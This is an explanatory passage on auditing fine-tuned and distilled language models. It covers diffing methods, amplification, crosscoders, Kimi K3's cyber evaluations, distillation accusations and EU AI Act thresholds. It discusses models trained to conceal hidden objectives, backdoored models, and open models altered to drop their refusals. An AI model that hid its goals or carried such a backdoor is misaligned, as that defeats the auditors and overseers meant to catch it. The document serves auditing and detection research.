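The derived model would still continue with "cake" only one time in 5,000, so someone reading its answers would probably notice nothing. But the word has become 20 times as likely, which stands out in a comparison of log-probabilities. Diff Mining uses logits instead, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Within a single context, both measures rank the changes in the same order.

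With the recommended settings, the method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then reports the 100 tokens that appear in the most lists. A tester doesn't need to have the training data or know its subject.

A model can be trained on several subjects, so Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens that tended to rise in the same contexts. They tested this on a model trained on false facts about baking and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about programming. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalized fragments from the headings of the training documents. The method therefore picks up accidental features of the training data as well as its subjects.

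A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and one of the false beliefs was that recipes get higher scores if they include chocolate. The researchers had then trained the model to hide these beliefs. Some teams auditing a similar model had failed to work out its hidden objective after tens of hours. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. With Spanish and multilingual texts, it also found words for colours, which matched another of the beliefs, this one about answers in Spanish.

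An auditor might have discovered fewer than a third of the beliefs, because the researchers matched the tokens to a list they already had, and some of the matches, such as "math" and "population", are vague. From "chocolate", an auditor would learn which subject to ask about, but not what the model believes about it. Kocher and colleagues reasonably recommend the method as a first step in an audit.

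### Making rare behaviours common

A tester can also exaggerate the difference between the models and see what the exaggerated model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this by choosing each token from adjusted logits:

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the logits of the base and derived models, and α sets how far to extend the change. In the cake example, an α of 1 would multiply the word's probability by about 20 again, from one in 5,000 to one in 250. The effect can grow over a long answer, because each amplified token becomes part of the context for the next.

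Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. When a user complained about her husband, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With an α of 0.3, the rate rose to about one in 30. A tester could therefore expect to see a harmful answer within a few dozen samples instead of thousands.

Amplification may also give early warning during training. Before RLVR, a small OLMo model refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. After 5 per cent of the training, it still refused every time, but the amplified version complied about once in 25. By the end of training, the model complied about once in 100 without amplification. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one mild request to one small model.

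In a third experiment, the model had a backdoor, meaning that it was trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of the hidden behaviour from one in 5,000 answers to one in 50. This worked because the model occasionally misbehaved without the trigger even before amplification. Goodfire acknowledges that a model with a perfect backdoor would never do so, and wants better test models.

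Amplification can't measure how common a behaviour is, because it deliberately exaggerates the behaviour. A tester who finds something worrying should look for it in the derived model's ordinary answers. Amplification also makes the text incoherent if α is too high. Kocher and colleagues argue that some rare words would need so much amplification that the text would become incoherent, whereas Diff Mining only reads the logits and doesn't need to produce coherent text.

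### Averaging differences in internal activity

A tester with access to both models' internal activity can look for changes that have very little effect on the final probabilities. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. The researchers first run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the base model's middle-layer activity from the derived model's. They then average the differences over all the samples, which largely cancels out the effects of individual texts and leaves any constant shift.

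They interpret this average difference in two ways. First, they give the model a prompt that repeats each word, insert the difference into the model in place of a word, and see which words the model predicts. For a model that had learned a preference for cats through subliminal learning, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they steer the derived model by adding the difference to its activity while it answers ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began to write about coffee for cat lovers.

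The researchers tested ADL on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had been narrowly fine-tuned on false facts, harmful advice, number lists that carried a preference, or a game in which the model hides a word. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out the purpose of the training, and could ask both the fine-tuned model and its base a limited number of questions.

| Information available to the agent | Identified the broad purpose | Identified most details |
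|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

ADL clearly helped, since the agent did better with ADL results and no questions than with 50 questions and no ADL results. But the researchers warn that these models are probably too easy to read. Every training document for the cake model was about cakes, so the model could improve its predictions by always leaning towards cakes. When the researchers removed this constant shift, all three models they checked got worse at predicting the training data. Two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

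Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade was no higher than the level for identifying the broad purpose. This was partly because the models learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. In the other two models, mixing reduced learning much less than it reduced detection. A developer who mixes data for ordinary reasons could therefore hide the purpose of the training unintentionally. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary documents for each one about the false facts.

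ADL detected little or no trace of broad chat training. Its results for models adapted to a specialist field were in between. The 91 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often ADL would succeed on the models that companies release. It is also weak evidence about new skills, because the test models had mostly learned beliefs and tendencies. Even when the agent correctly names a subject such as chemistry, a tester has to measure what the model can do in it.

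### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that works on two models at once. It learns a dictionary in which each entry is a possible concept, such as refusal or a false statement by the user. For each token, it estimates how active every concept is and then reconstructs both models' activity:

base activity ≈ f1 × b1 + f2 × b2 + …

derived activity ≈ f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + …

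Both lines use the same strengths (f1, f2 and so on), only a few of which are above zero for any token. The directions differ because b1 represents the first concept in the base model and d1 represents it in the derived model. If b1 has a length of zero and d1 does not, the concept appears to exist only in the derived model.

That conclusion can be wrong. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish work on model internals, reported that crosscoders found almost the same number of "exclusive" concepts in each of the two models compared. The interpretable ones were also similar in kind, which is odd if they are really exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the way the original crosscoders learn. To keep the number of active concepts small, training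 adds a penalty proportional to

f × (length of b + length of d)

This penalty can make a concept look absent from the base model when it is present. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1, the base model represents it with a direction 0.1 long, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of length. Including that direction would add 0.02 to the penalty, while leaving it out would add only 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error. The crosscoder therefore sets the base model's direction for the concept to zero.

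The penalty can also split a shared concept in two. One entry with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate entries, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, have the same total penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, and the split version looks as if the derived model lost one concept and gained another.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly new concept was needed to explain each model's activity, then took the ratio of the base model's amount to the chat model's. A ratio near zero means that the base model hardly uses the concept, and a ratio near one means that both models use it equally. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original type of crosscoder labeled 3,176 concepts as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed this test.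 Most of those found by a newer type, called BatchTopK, passed. BatchTopK has no penalty on length and keeps only the most active entries, up to a fixed number, so splitting a concept into several entries uses up more of that number.

Many of the remaining concepts made sense. Some responded to particular reasons for refusing, others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

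Minder and colleagues then added the crosscoder's concepts to the base model's activity and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. This removed 78 per cent of the difference from the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens, but only 59 per cent over whole answers. Over whole answers, the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as its dictionary of concepts did. A list of concepts can therefore leave out much of what changed, even when it looks convincing.

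Crosscoders also can't yet settle whether training elicits or creates abilities. Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. They note that earlier studies of model differences suggested fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities, but that conclusive evidence is lacking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, also lists attributing a concept to fine-tuning as a challenge. One remedy it describes is to train a dictionary on the base model and then adapt it in stages, changing the text and the model separately. According to another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, this separates the effects of data and model more clearly than crosscoders do, but it requires both models and the data used to train them.

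### Crosscoders for small changes

The effects of narrow fine-tuning are hard to find with an ordinary crosscoder. Such fine-tuning changes little of the model's activity, so a crosscoder that misses the change can still reconstruct both models well. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the models. The method reserved 80 per cent of the dictionary for concepts that the models don't share, and included text written by each model to make small differences more visible.

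The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with the same four kinds of narrow training as in the ADL study. For each model, they steered with the three concepts that looked most specific to the fine-tuned version, to see whether this affected the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant concept in all ten models. An older type of crosscoder, with a reserved section for shared concepts, succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, as different parts of the paper give different counts.

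Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero, but they counted misses, meaning models in which the method found nothing relevant. They did test for false positives by comparing two identical copies of Llama, and no concept stood out. That result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activity. A harder test would check whether the method reports something alarming in a model with harmless training. The ten models' narrow training also probably left unusually clear traces, a weakness shared with the ADL study.

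Adding some of the concepts to the base model's activations made it behave like the fine-tuned one. The base model normally denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when steered. Steering it with concepts from the models trained on bad advice made it give misaligned answers. Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign of a latent capability. This is plausible for misaligned advice, and it agrees with OpenAI's work on persona features. It is less convincing for the invented baking fact, because the steering direction came from a comparison with a model that had learned that fact, so steering may supply the information instead of finding it in the base model.

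### Measuring the change in weights

The most direct comparison is to subtract one model's weights from the other's. The result is a set of tables with millions or billions of numbers, so researchers often summarise each table by its rank, the number of independent directions in which it changes the model. A low rank suggests that the change is small and targeted rather than diffuse.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that the rank of a fine-tuning update means little unless it is compared with that of random noise. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions produced an update that used 97 per cent of the possible directions, counting any at least 1 per cent as strong as the strongest. Random noise used 99.6 per cent, so the update looked almost random by this measure. Measured by stable rank, which gives more weight to the strongest directions,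 the update was 4.5 times more concentrated than noise. Both results are correct, because the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

Even a clear difference from noise doesn't show that the model learned anything useful. Training on Wikipedia or Python code produced a similar pattern to training on instructions, and training on text with shuffled words produced the most concentrated change. Rank measures can also miss a harmful change. A random change of the same size as a real one barely altered one common rank measure of the full weights but cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K word problems from 60 to 5 per cent. Altaf therefore recommends comparing every rank with that of random noise, and testing claims about a particular kind of training against a control without that training.

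The strongest directions may still be useful for finding a behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the dominant direction of each table of weight changes to isolate behaviours that researchers have trained into a model. Running the model is a useful check on such a result, because training on nonsense can also produce a strong direction, as it did with Altaf's scrambled text.

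### When the base model is missing or unknown

All of these comparisons can mislead if the supposed base model is the wrong one. Altaf found an example in OLMo 2 1B, whose developers publish several stages of its training. The main released version of the base model was unrelated to the instruction-tuned version. The difference between them still looked like ordinary fine-tuning, with a stable rank of 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the real change and 0.336 for noise. Altaf identified the likely base among the checkpoints from earlier training but did not learn why the main version was different.

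He found the error by calculating the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The mismatched pair scored 0.00 and the corrected pair 0.995. The seven ordinary pairs of base and instruction-tuned models he checked all scored at least 0.99. Specialist models with much more additional training, such as Qwen2.5-Math, scored only 0.20 to 0.60, so a low score doesn't rule out descent. The check requires both sets of weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they can use only through a company's website or programming interface.

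An earlier ancestor can sometimes be used in place of the base model. ADL's developers compared fine-tuned chat models with the pretrained models they came from, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before because the narrow training left such a strong trace. A weaker trace might be hard to distinguish from the other changes.

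If no ancestor is available, a tester can compare the model with an unrelated one. Reading paired answers works for any two models, but Diff Mining works only if both divide text into the same tokens. ADL subtracts one model's activity from the other's, which makes sense only if both represent information in nearly the same way. Anthropic's researchers developed a crosscoder for models with different designs, with one section for shared concepts and one for concepts found only in each model. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a concept in Qwen that affected its censorship of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The concept reappeared in all five runs of the method.

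Comparing a model with an unrelated one can flag thousands of concepts, perhaps only a few of which matter, and it doesn't show where they came from. A concept missing from the unrelated model may have come from pretraining, fine-tuning or a teacher model. For example, Anthropic found a censorship concept in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen3 model on reasoning from its own R1. The concept could have come from Qwen3 or R1, and the researchers' comparison with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b can't show which.

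## Released models: what outside observers have found

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers made the derived model themselves or knew its base model and training data. Developers have released many derived models, and people who come across them often know neither the base model nor the training data.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and linked each one to the parent its publisher had named. Leaving out merges, adapters and quantised versions, they counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child. In about 41,000 of these, or roughly one in five, the parent was itself fine-tuned from another model, so tests of the original model leave out at least two rounds of training. About 11,000 models had a recorded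 great-grandparent. With every kind of derived model included, some families reached nearly 40 generations.

IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. The other 128 descended from two of the fine-tuned versions, so any change introduced in those two could have spread to most of the family.

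A parent model's card, the page that describes the model and its limits, is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. The cards of about 30 per cent of derived models contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The listed task changes in 23 per cent of cases, for example from generating text to classifying it, so tests chosen for the parent may not suit the derived model.

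These figures leave out the teacher models used in distillation and any relationship that publishers did not record. A model distilled from Claude or GPT would appear in the tree only as a child of the model that supplied its starting weights.

### Models that no longer refuse

In May 2026, the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered versions of open models from Google and Meta. The models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the *Financial Times* report as reprinted in The Irish Times. The maker of one tool for altering models said that, by his own count, people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total. The number of downloads doesn't show how many people used the models.

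Removing refusals can make a model look far more capable than it was, because a test score combines two things:

chance of a correct answer = chance that the model tries × chance that it is right when it tries

Suppose a model attempts one in 100 hazardous questions and gets 60 per cent of those attempts right. It will answer 0.6 per cent of all the questions correctly. An altered version that attempts every question with the same accuracy will answer 60 per cent correctly, a hundredfold increase, although the alteration added no knowledge. If that accuracy were only 5 per cent, most of the altered version's answers would be wrong.

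The *Financial Times* tests showed that the models responded, but the newspaper did not report how many of the answers were accurate. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own before release. A person close to Meta said that the company also assesses its open models' capabilities before release. Such evaluations predict what an altered version could do only if they measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI measured this for gpt-oss by training the model to stop refusing before testing it.

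### The cyber tests of Kimi K3

Refusals did not hinder the most detailed outside test of a recent open model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that evaluate AI models, tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks and published the results a week after the launch in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

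The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. At the final stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. The second test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

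The institutes compared K3 with the strongest US models and with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). CAISI had judged in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. The US models' ExploitBench score in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

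| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities taken to the final stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models succeeded in six and seven. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

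This comparison comes closer to measuring capability than most, because the institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The result is still preliminary because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. UK AISI planned to test K3 more broadly after Moonshot released the weights.

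### Does distillation explain the gap?

K3's cyber results look weak compared with its general ones. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, says K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, including programming. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained plenty of ordinary programming but few cyberattacks, because Anthropic's safeguards block requests for cyberattacks. K3 would then have learned ordinary programming much better than cyberattacks.

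This is plausible, but Anthropic's own *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even if the teacher's answers contain little about those subjects. The two claims are compatible if the transfer is only partial. In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, training on harmless answers closed only part of the gap to the stronger model, so a student model could improve a good deal and still remain far behind.

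K3 could also lag for reasons unrelated to distillation. Moonshot may have trained it less on cyber tasks, or chosen training data that suits popular benchmarks. Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps of the network attack were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 93 per cent of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, while one that got each step right 98.7 per cent of the time would finish about two in three. Those completion rates are close to those of K3 and the best US models, respectively, even though the success rates per step differ by less than six percentage points.

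GLM-5.2 does not show the same unevenness. CAISI found its overall abilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber abilities comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. This may not count against The Decoder's idea, even though Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude too. Anthropic says that campaign took place in June and July, which may have been too late to affect a model released on 16 June. A better test would be whether K3 also lags in other subjects that Claude's safeguards block, but the joint assessment covered only cybersecurity.

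### What the US companies allege

Distillation is a normal way to build models. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, used it to develop Olmo 3, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026). The practice is disputed when a company uses another company's model as a teacher without permission. Anthropic, which does not offer Claude commercially in China, says that Chinese developers have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers.

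Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three companies of such attacks. Anthropic's September report accused more companies and gave much larger numbers. The table shows its main figures. An exchange is one request and Claude's reply.

| Company | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million |
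| MiniMax | February | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September (May to July) | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September (May to July) | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September (14 days in July) | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | September (17 days in June and July) | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September (20 days in March and April) | over 400,000 |

If the companies used these exchanges for training, there were enough of them to matter. The OpenThoughts student's scores changed considerably after training on only 31,600 examples. But the exchanges may not all have been training examples, because Anthropic says that some of the companies also used Claude to grade answers or clean up data. K3 is about 400 times the size of the OpenThoughts student, so the same number of examples might also affect it differently.

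In February, Anthropic said it had used internet addresses and details of the requests to link them to the companies it named, and that some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies. It supports restrictions on chip exports to China and cites distillation as a further reason for them.

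OpenAI has published less. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. On 30 September 2026, it said that people working for Moonshot were behind the core of a campaign to extract its models' reasoning. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this. OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July, and the number of suspicious users was still rising on 28 July, 12 days after K3's launch. Most of what the campaign collected therefore came too late to explain K3's abilities at launch.

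Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA repeated this claim in a joint advisory and added that Moonshot had used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*. The agencies named six companies and dated the earliest campaign, DeepSeek's, to late 2024 at the latest, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. Anthropic's own case against Moonshot mostly concerns Claude Opus models, so it supports the general accusation of distillation better than the specific one about Fable.

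### What the accused companies reply

Moonshot rejected the claim about K3 on 21 July. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said K3's improvement came from the company's own innovations and K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* lists three techniques he credited. One is an optimiser, which he said gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of text as other methods get from 40 trillion. The other two change how the model handles long texts and how its layers pass information to one another.

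Huang's answer does not rule out distillation, since a company can invent a better optimiser and also include Claude's answers in its training data. But having some of those answers in the data would not make K3 a copy. Even Dean Ball, a critic of the model at OpenAI, accepted that distillation alone could not have produced its performance, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Huang spoke two months before the detailed accusations of September, so he did not address them.

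Other researchers also doubted the US government's case. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some drew attention to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese government has called such claims groundless. Fudan University (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that US companies and politicians have turned into a policy dispute.

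### The missing comparison model

If Anthropic is right about every exchange, then Moonshot collected Claude's answers and perhaps trained on them, but it would still be unclear how much of K3's ability came from them. Measuring that would require comparing K3 with an otherwise identical model trained without Claude's answers. OpenAI had comparison models in its own study of reasoning traces, but outsiders have no such version of K3.

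Nobody can calculate what share of the gap distillation closed unless they know what K3 would have scored without Claude's answers. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and the leading US models scored 76. The published results are consistent with K3 scoring either 30 or 10 per cent without Claude's answers. If it would have scored 30, distillation closed 2 of the 46 points between that score and the US models', or about 4 per cent. If it would have scored 10, distillation closed 22 of 66 points, or a third.

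Having K3's weights doesn't solve this problem, because researchers can't compare them with Claude's, which are secret. They could still compare the two models' answers, but similar answers might come from similar training data or from text by Claude that people had posted online.

Outsiders may not be certain which model they are testing. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. If this is true, some people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were judging Claude's abilities. Testers can avoid the problem by running the released weights on their own computers.

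### When a model calls itself Claude

Soon after K3's launch, people shared a screenshot of it introducing itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt's statistical analysis found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, The Insider reports. Many people took this as a sign of distillation, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sometimes misidentifies itself, giving its name as DeepSeek when users ask in Chinese.

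In 2026, researchers tested how easily a model can pick up another model's name. They collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several teacher models, removed any that mentioned an AI model or company, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. They then asked each model 22 questions about identity, repeating each question eight times. The table shows the results for the pretrained version of OLMo-3-32B.

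| Source of the training answers | Identified as GPT | Identified as Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 52.8% |

Training on a thousand of Claude's ordinary answers was enough to make OLMo call itself Claude about half the time. This resembles subliminal learning but probably has a different cause. Recent pretraining data contains many chatbot conversations, so a pretrained model has probably learned what Claude's writing looks like and what name goes with it. The effect was larger in models with more recent pretraining data. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in crude, broken English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tried and fell by more than half in the third.

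A model can also give its correct name despite having been distilled from another model. Training on GPT-5.5's answers had little effect on how OLMo identified itself, and some models that had already learned their own names hardly changed. A company that distilled a rival's model could hide this by training the student to give the right name. The experiment had only one training run per condition, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

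When a student model calls itself by its teacher's name, little can be inferred about what else it has learned. A large Qwen model called itself Claude 40 per cent of the time after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4 per cent after training on answers by people. But when researchers asked the Claude-trained model about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China in all five answers, whereas Claude described its status as contested. K3 also calls itself Claude, which makes it somewhat more likely that its training data included Claude's text. That text could have come from a deliberate campaign or from ordinary web pages, and in either case the name doesn't show where K3 learned to attack a network.

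## Testing derived models before deployment: rules and practice

Outside observers could not tell where Kimi K3's abilities came from, because they lacked its training records and had no version trained without Claude's answers. The developer of a derived model knows what training data it used and usually has the base model, so it can look for new abilities before release. In the European Union, the AI Act determines which developers must do this.

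The Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a language model is general-purpose.

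These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

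Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For many large language models, the Commission accepts the usual estimate of training computation, 6 × parameters × training tokens. Further training leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modification exceeds the threshold if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.54 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens. A company modifying it would have to train on more than 6 trillion tokens to become the provider of the modified version under this test.

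Modifiers often don't know how much computation went into the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. This can make the threshold much stricter. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier who knows that figure can use up to 10^26 FLOP, while one who can't estimate it can use only about 3.3 × 10^24, 30 times less.

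A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the modified model is one with systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models, including risk assessment and notifying the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

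The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. Neither the FAQ nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* covers further answers from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to CADE, a modifier's duties may also depend on how much operational control it has over the resulting system. The Office expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

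### How the one-third test compares with the evidence

The Commission chose this threshold because it expects this amount of training to change a model significantly. This is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that training below the threshold changes a model only slightly.

OpenThinker3-7B learned from 1.2 million examples, and its score on the HMMT maths competition rose from 2 to 43 per cent. Even if each example contained 30,000 tokens and the developers went through the whole set ten times, the training would total 360 billion tokens. For a base model pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 6 trillion, nearly 17 times as many. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that caused emergent misalignment would total about 6 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each, or a millionth of the threshold. A threshold based on the number of changed weights would work no better, since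 training just 13 parameters raised a Qwen model's average maths score by ten points.

Under the guidelines, the one-third test is only indicative, so a modification that uses little compute but greatly changes a model's capabilities could in principle still make the modifier a provider. But the FAQ presents the threshold as the specific condition, so a developer relying on the FAQ would probably conclude that ordinary fine-tuning never creates these duties.

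Drawing on their compliance work, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the threshold can miss modifications that use little compute but change a model's risks. They suggest that a cautious company should document every modification. A more pragmatic company could assume that it has a provider's duties only if its modification crosses the threshold or clearly changes the model's behaviour, generality or risk. It would have to defend that judgement if challenged, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual revenue.

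Endal and colleagues also see a problem with timing, because a company that substantially modifies an older model may have duties immediately, while the original provider has until August 2027 to produce its documentation.

A much lower threshold could cover far more models than a regulator could examine. Laufer and colleagues counted more than 190,000 links between parent models and fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face. A threshold based on computation is also practical because developers can estimate computation before training begins. It would be useful to add a short, inexpensive set of hazard tests, which the modifier could run before and after training, investigating further if the scores rose. The Commission's priorities for 2026 include reviewing a compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but that could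 mean the 10^25 line for systemic risk instead of the one-third test.

### Distilled and merged models

A distilled model can gain much of its ability from computation that the Commission doesn't count. When calculating whether a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, its provider must count the computation used to pretrain any weights the model started from and to generate training data that isn't public, including answers the provider later discarded. The provider need not count the computation used to train the teacher model.

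Suppose one company trains a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP, and another trains a student on the teacher's answers. If the student's total training compute, including its base model's pretraining, is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it stays below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP however much it has learned. The Act also covers models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute. But the student's developer would have no automatic duty to notify the Commission, which would have to find out about the model some other way.

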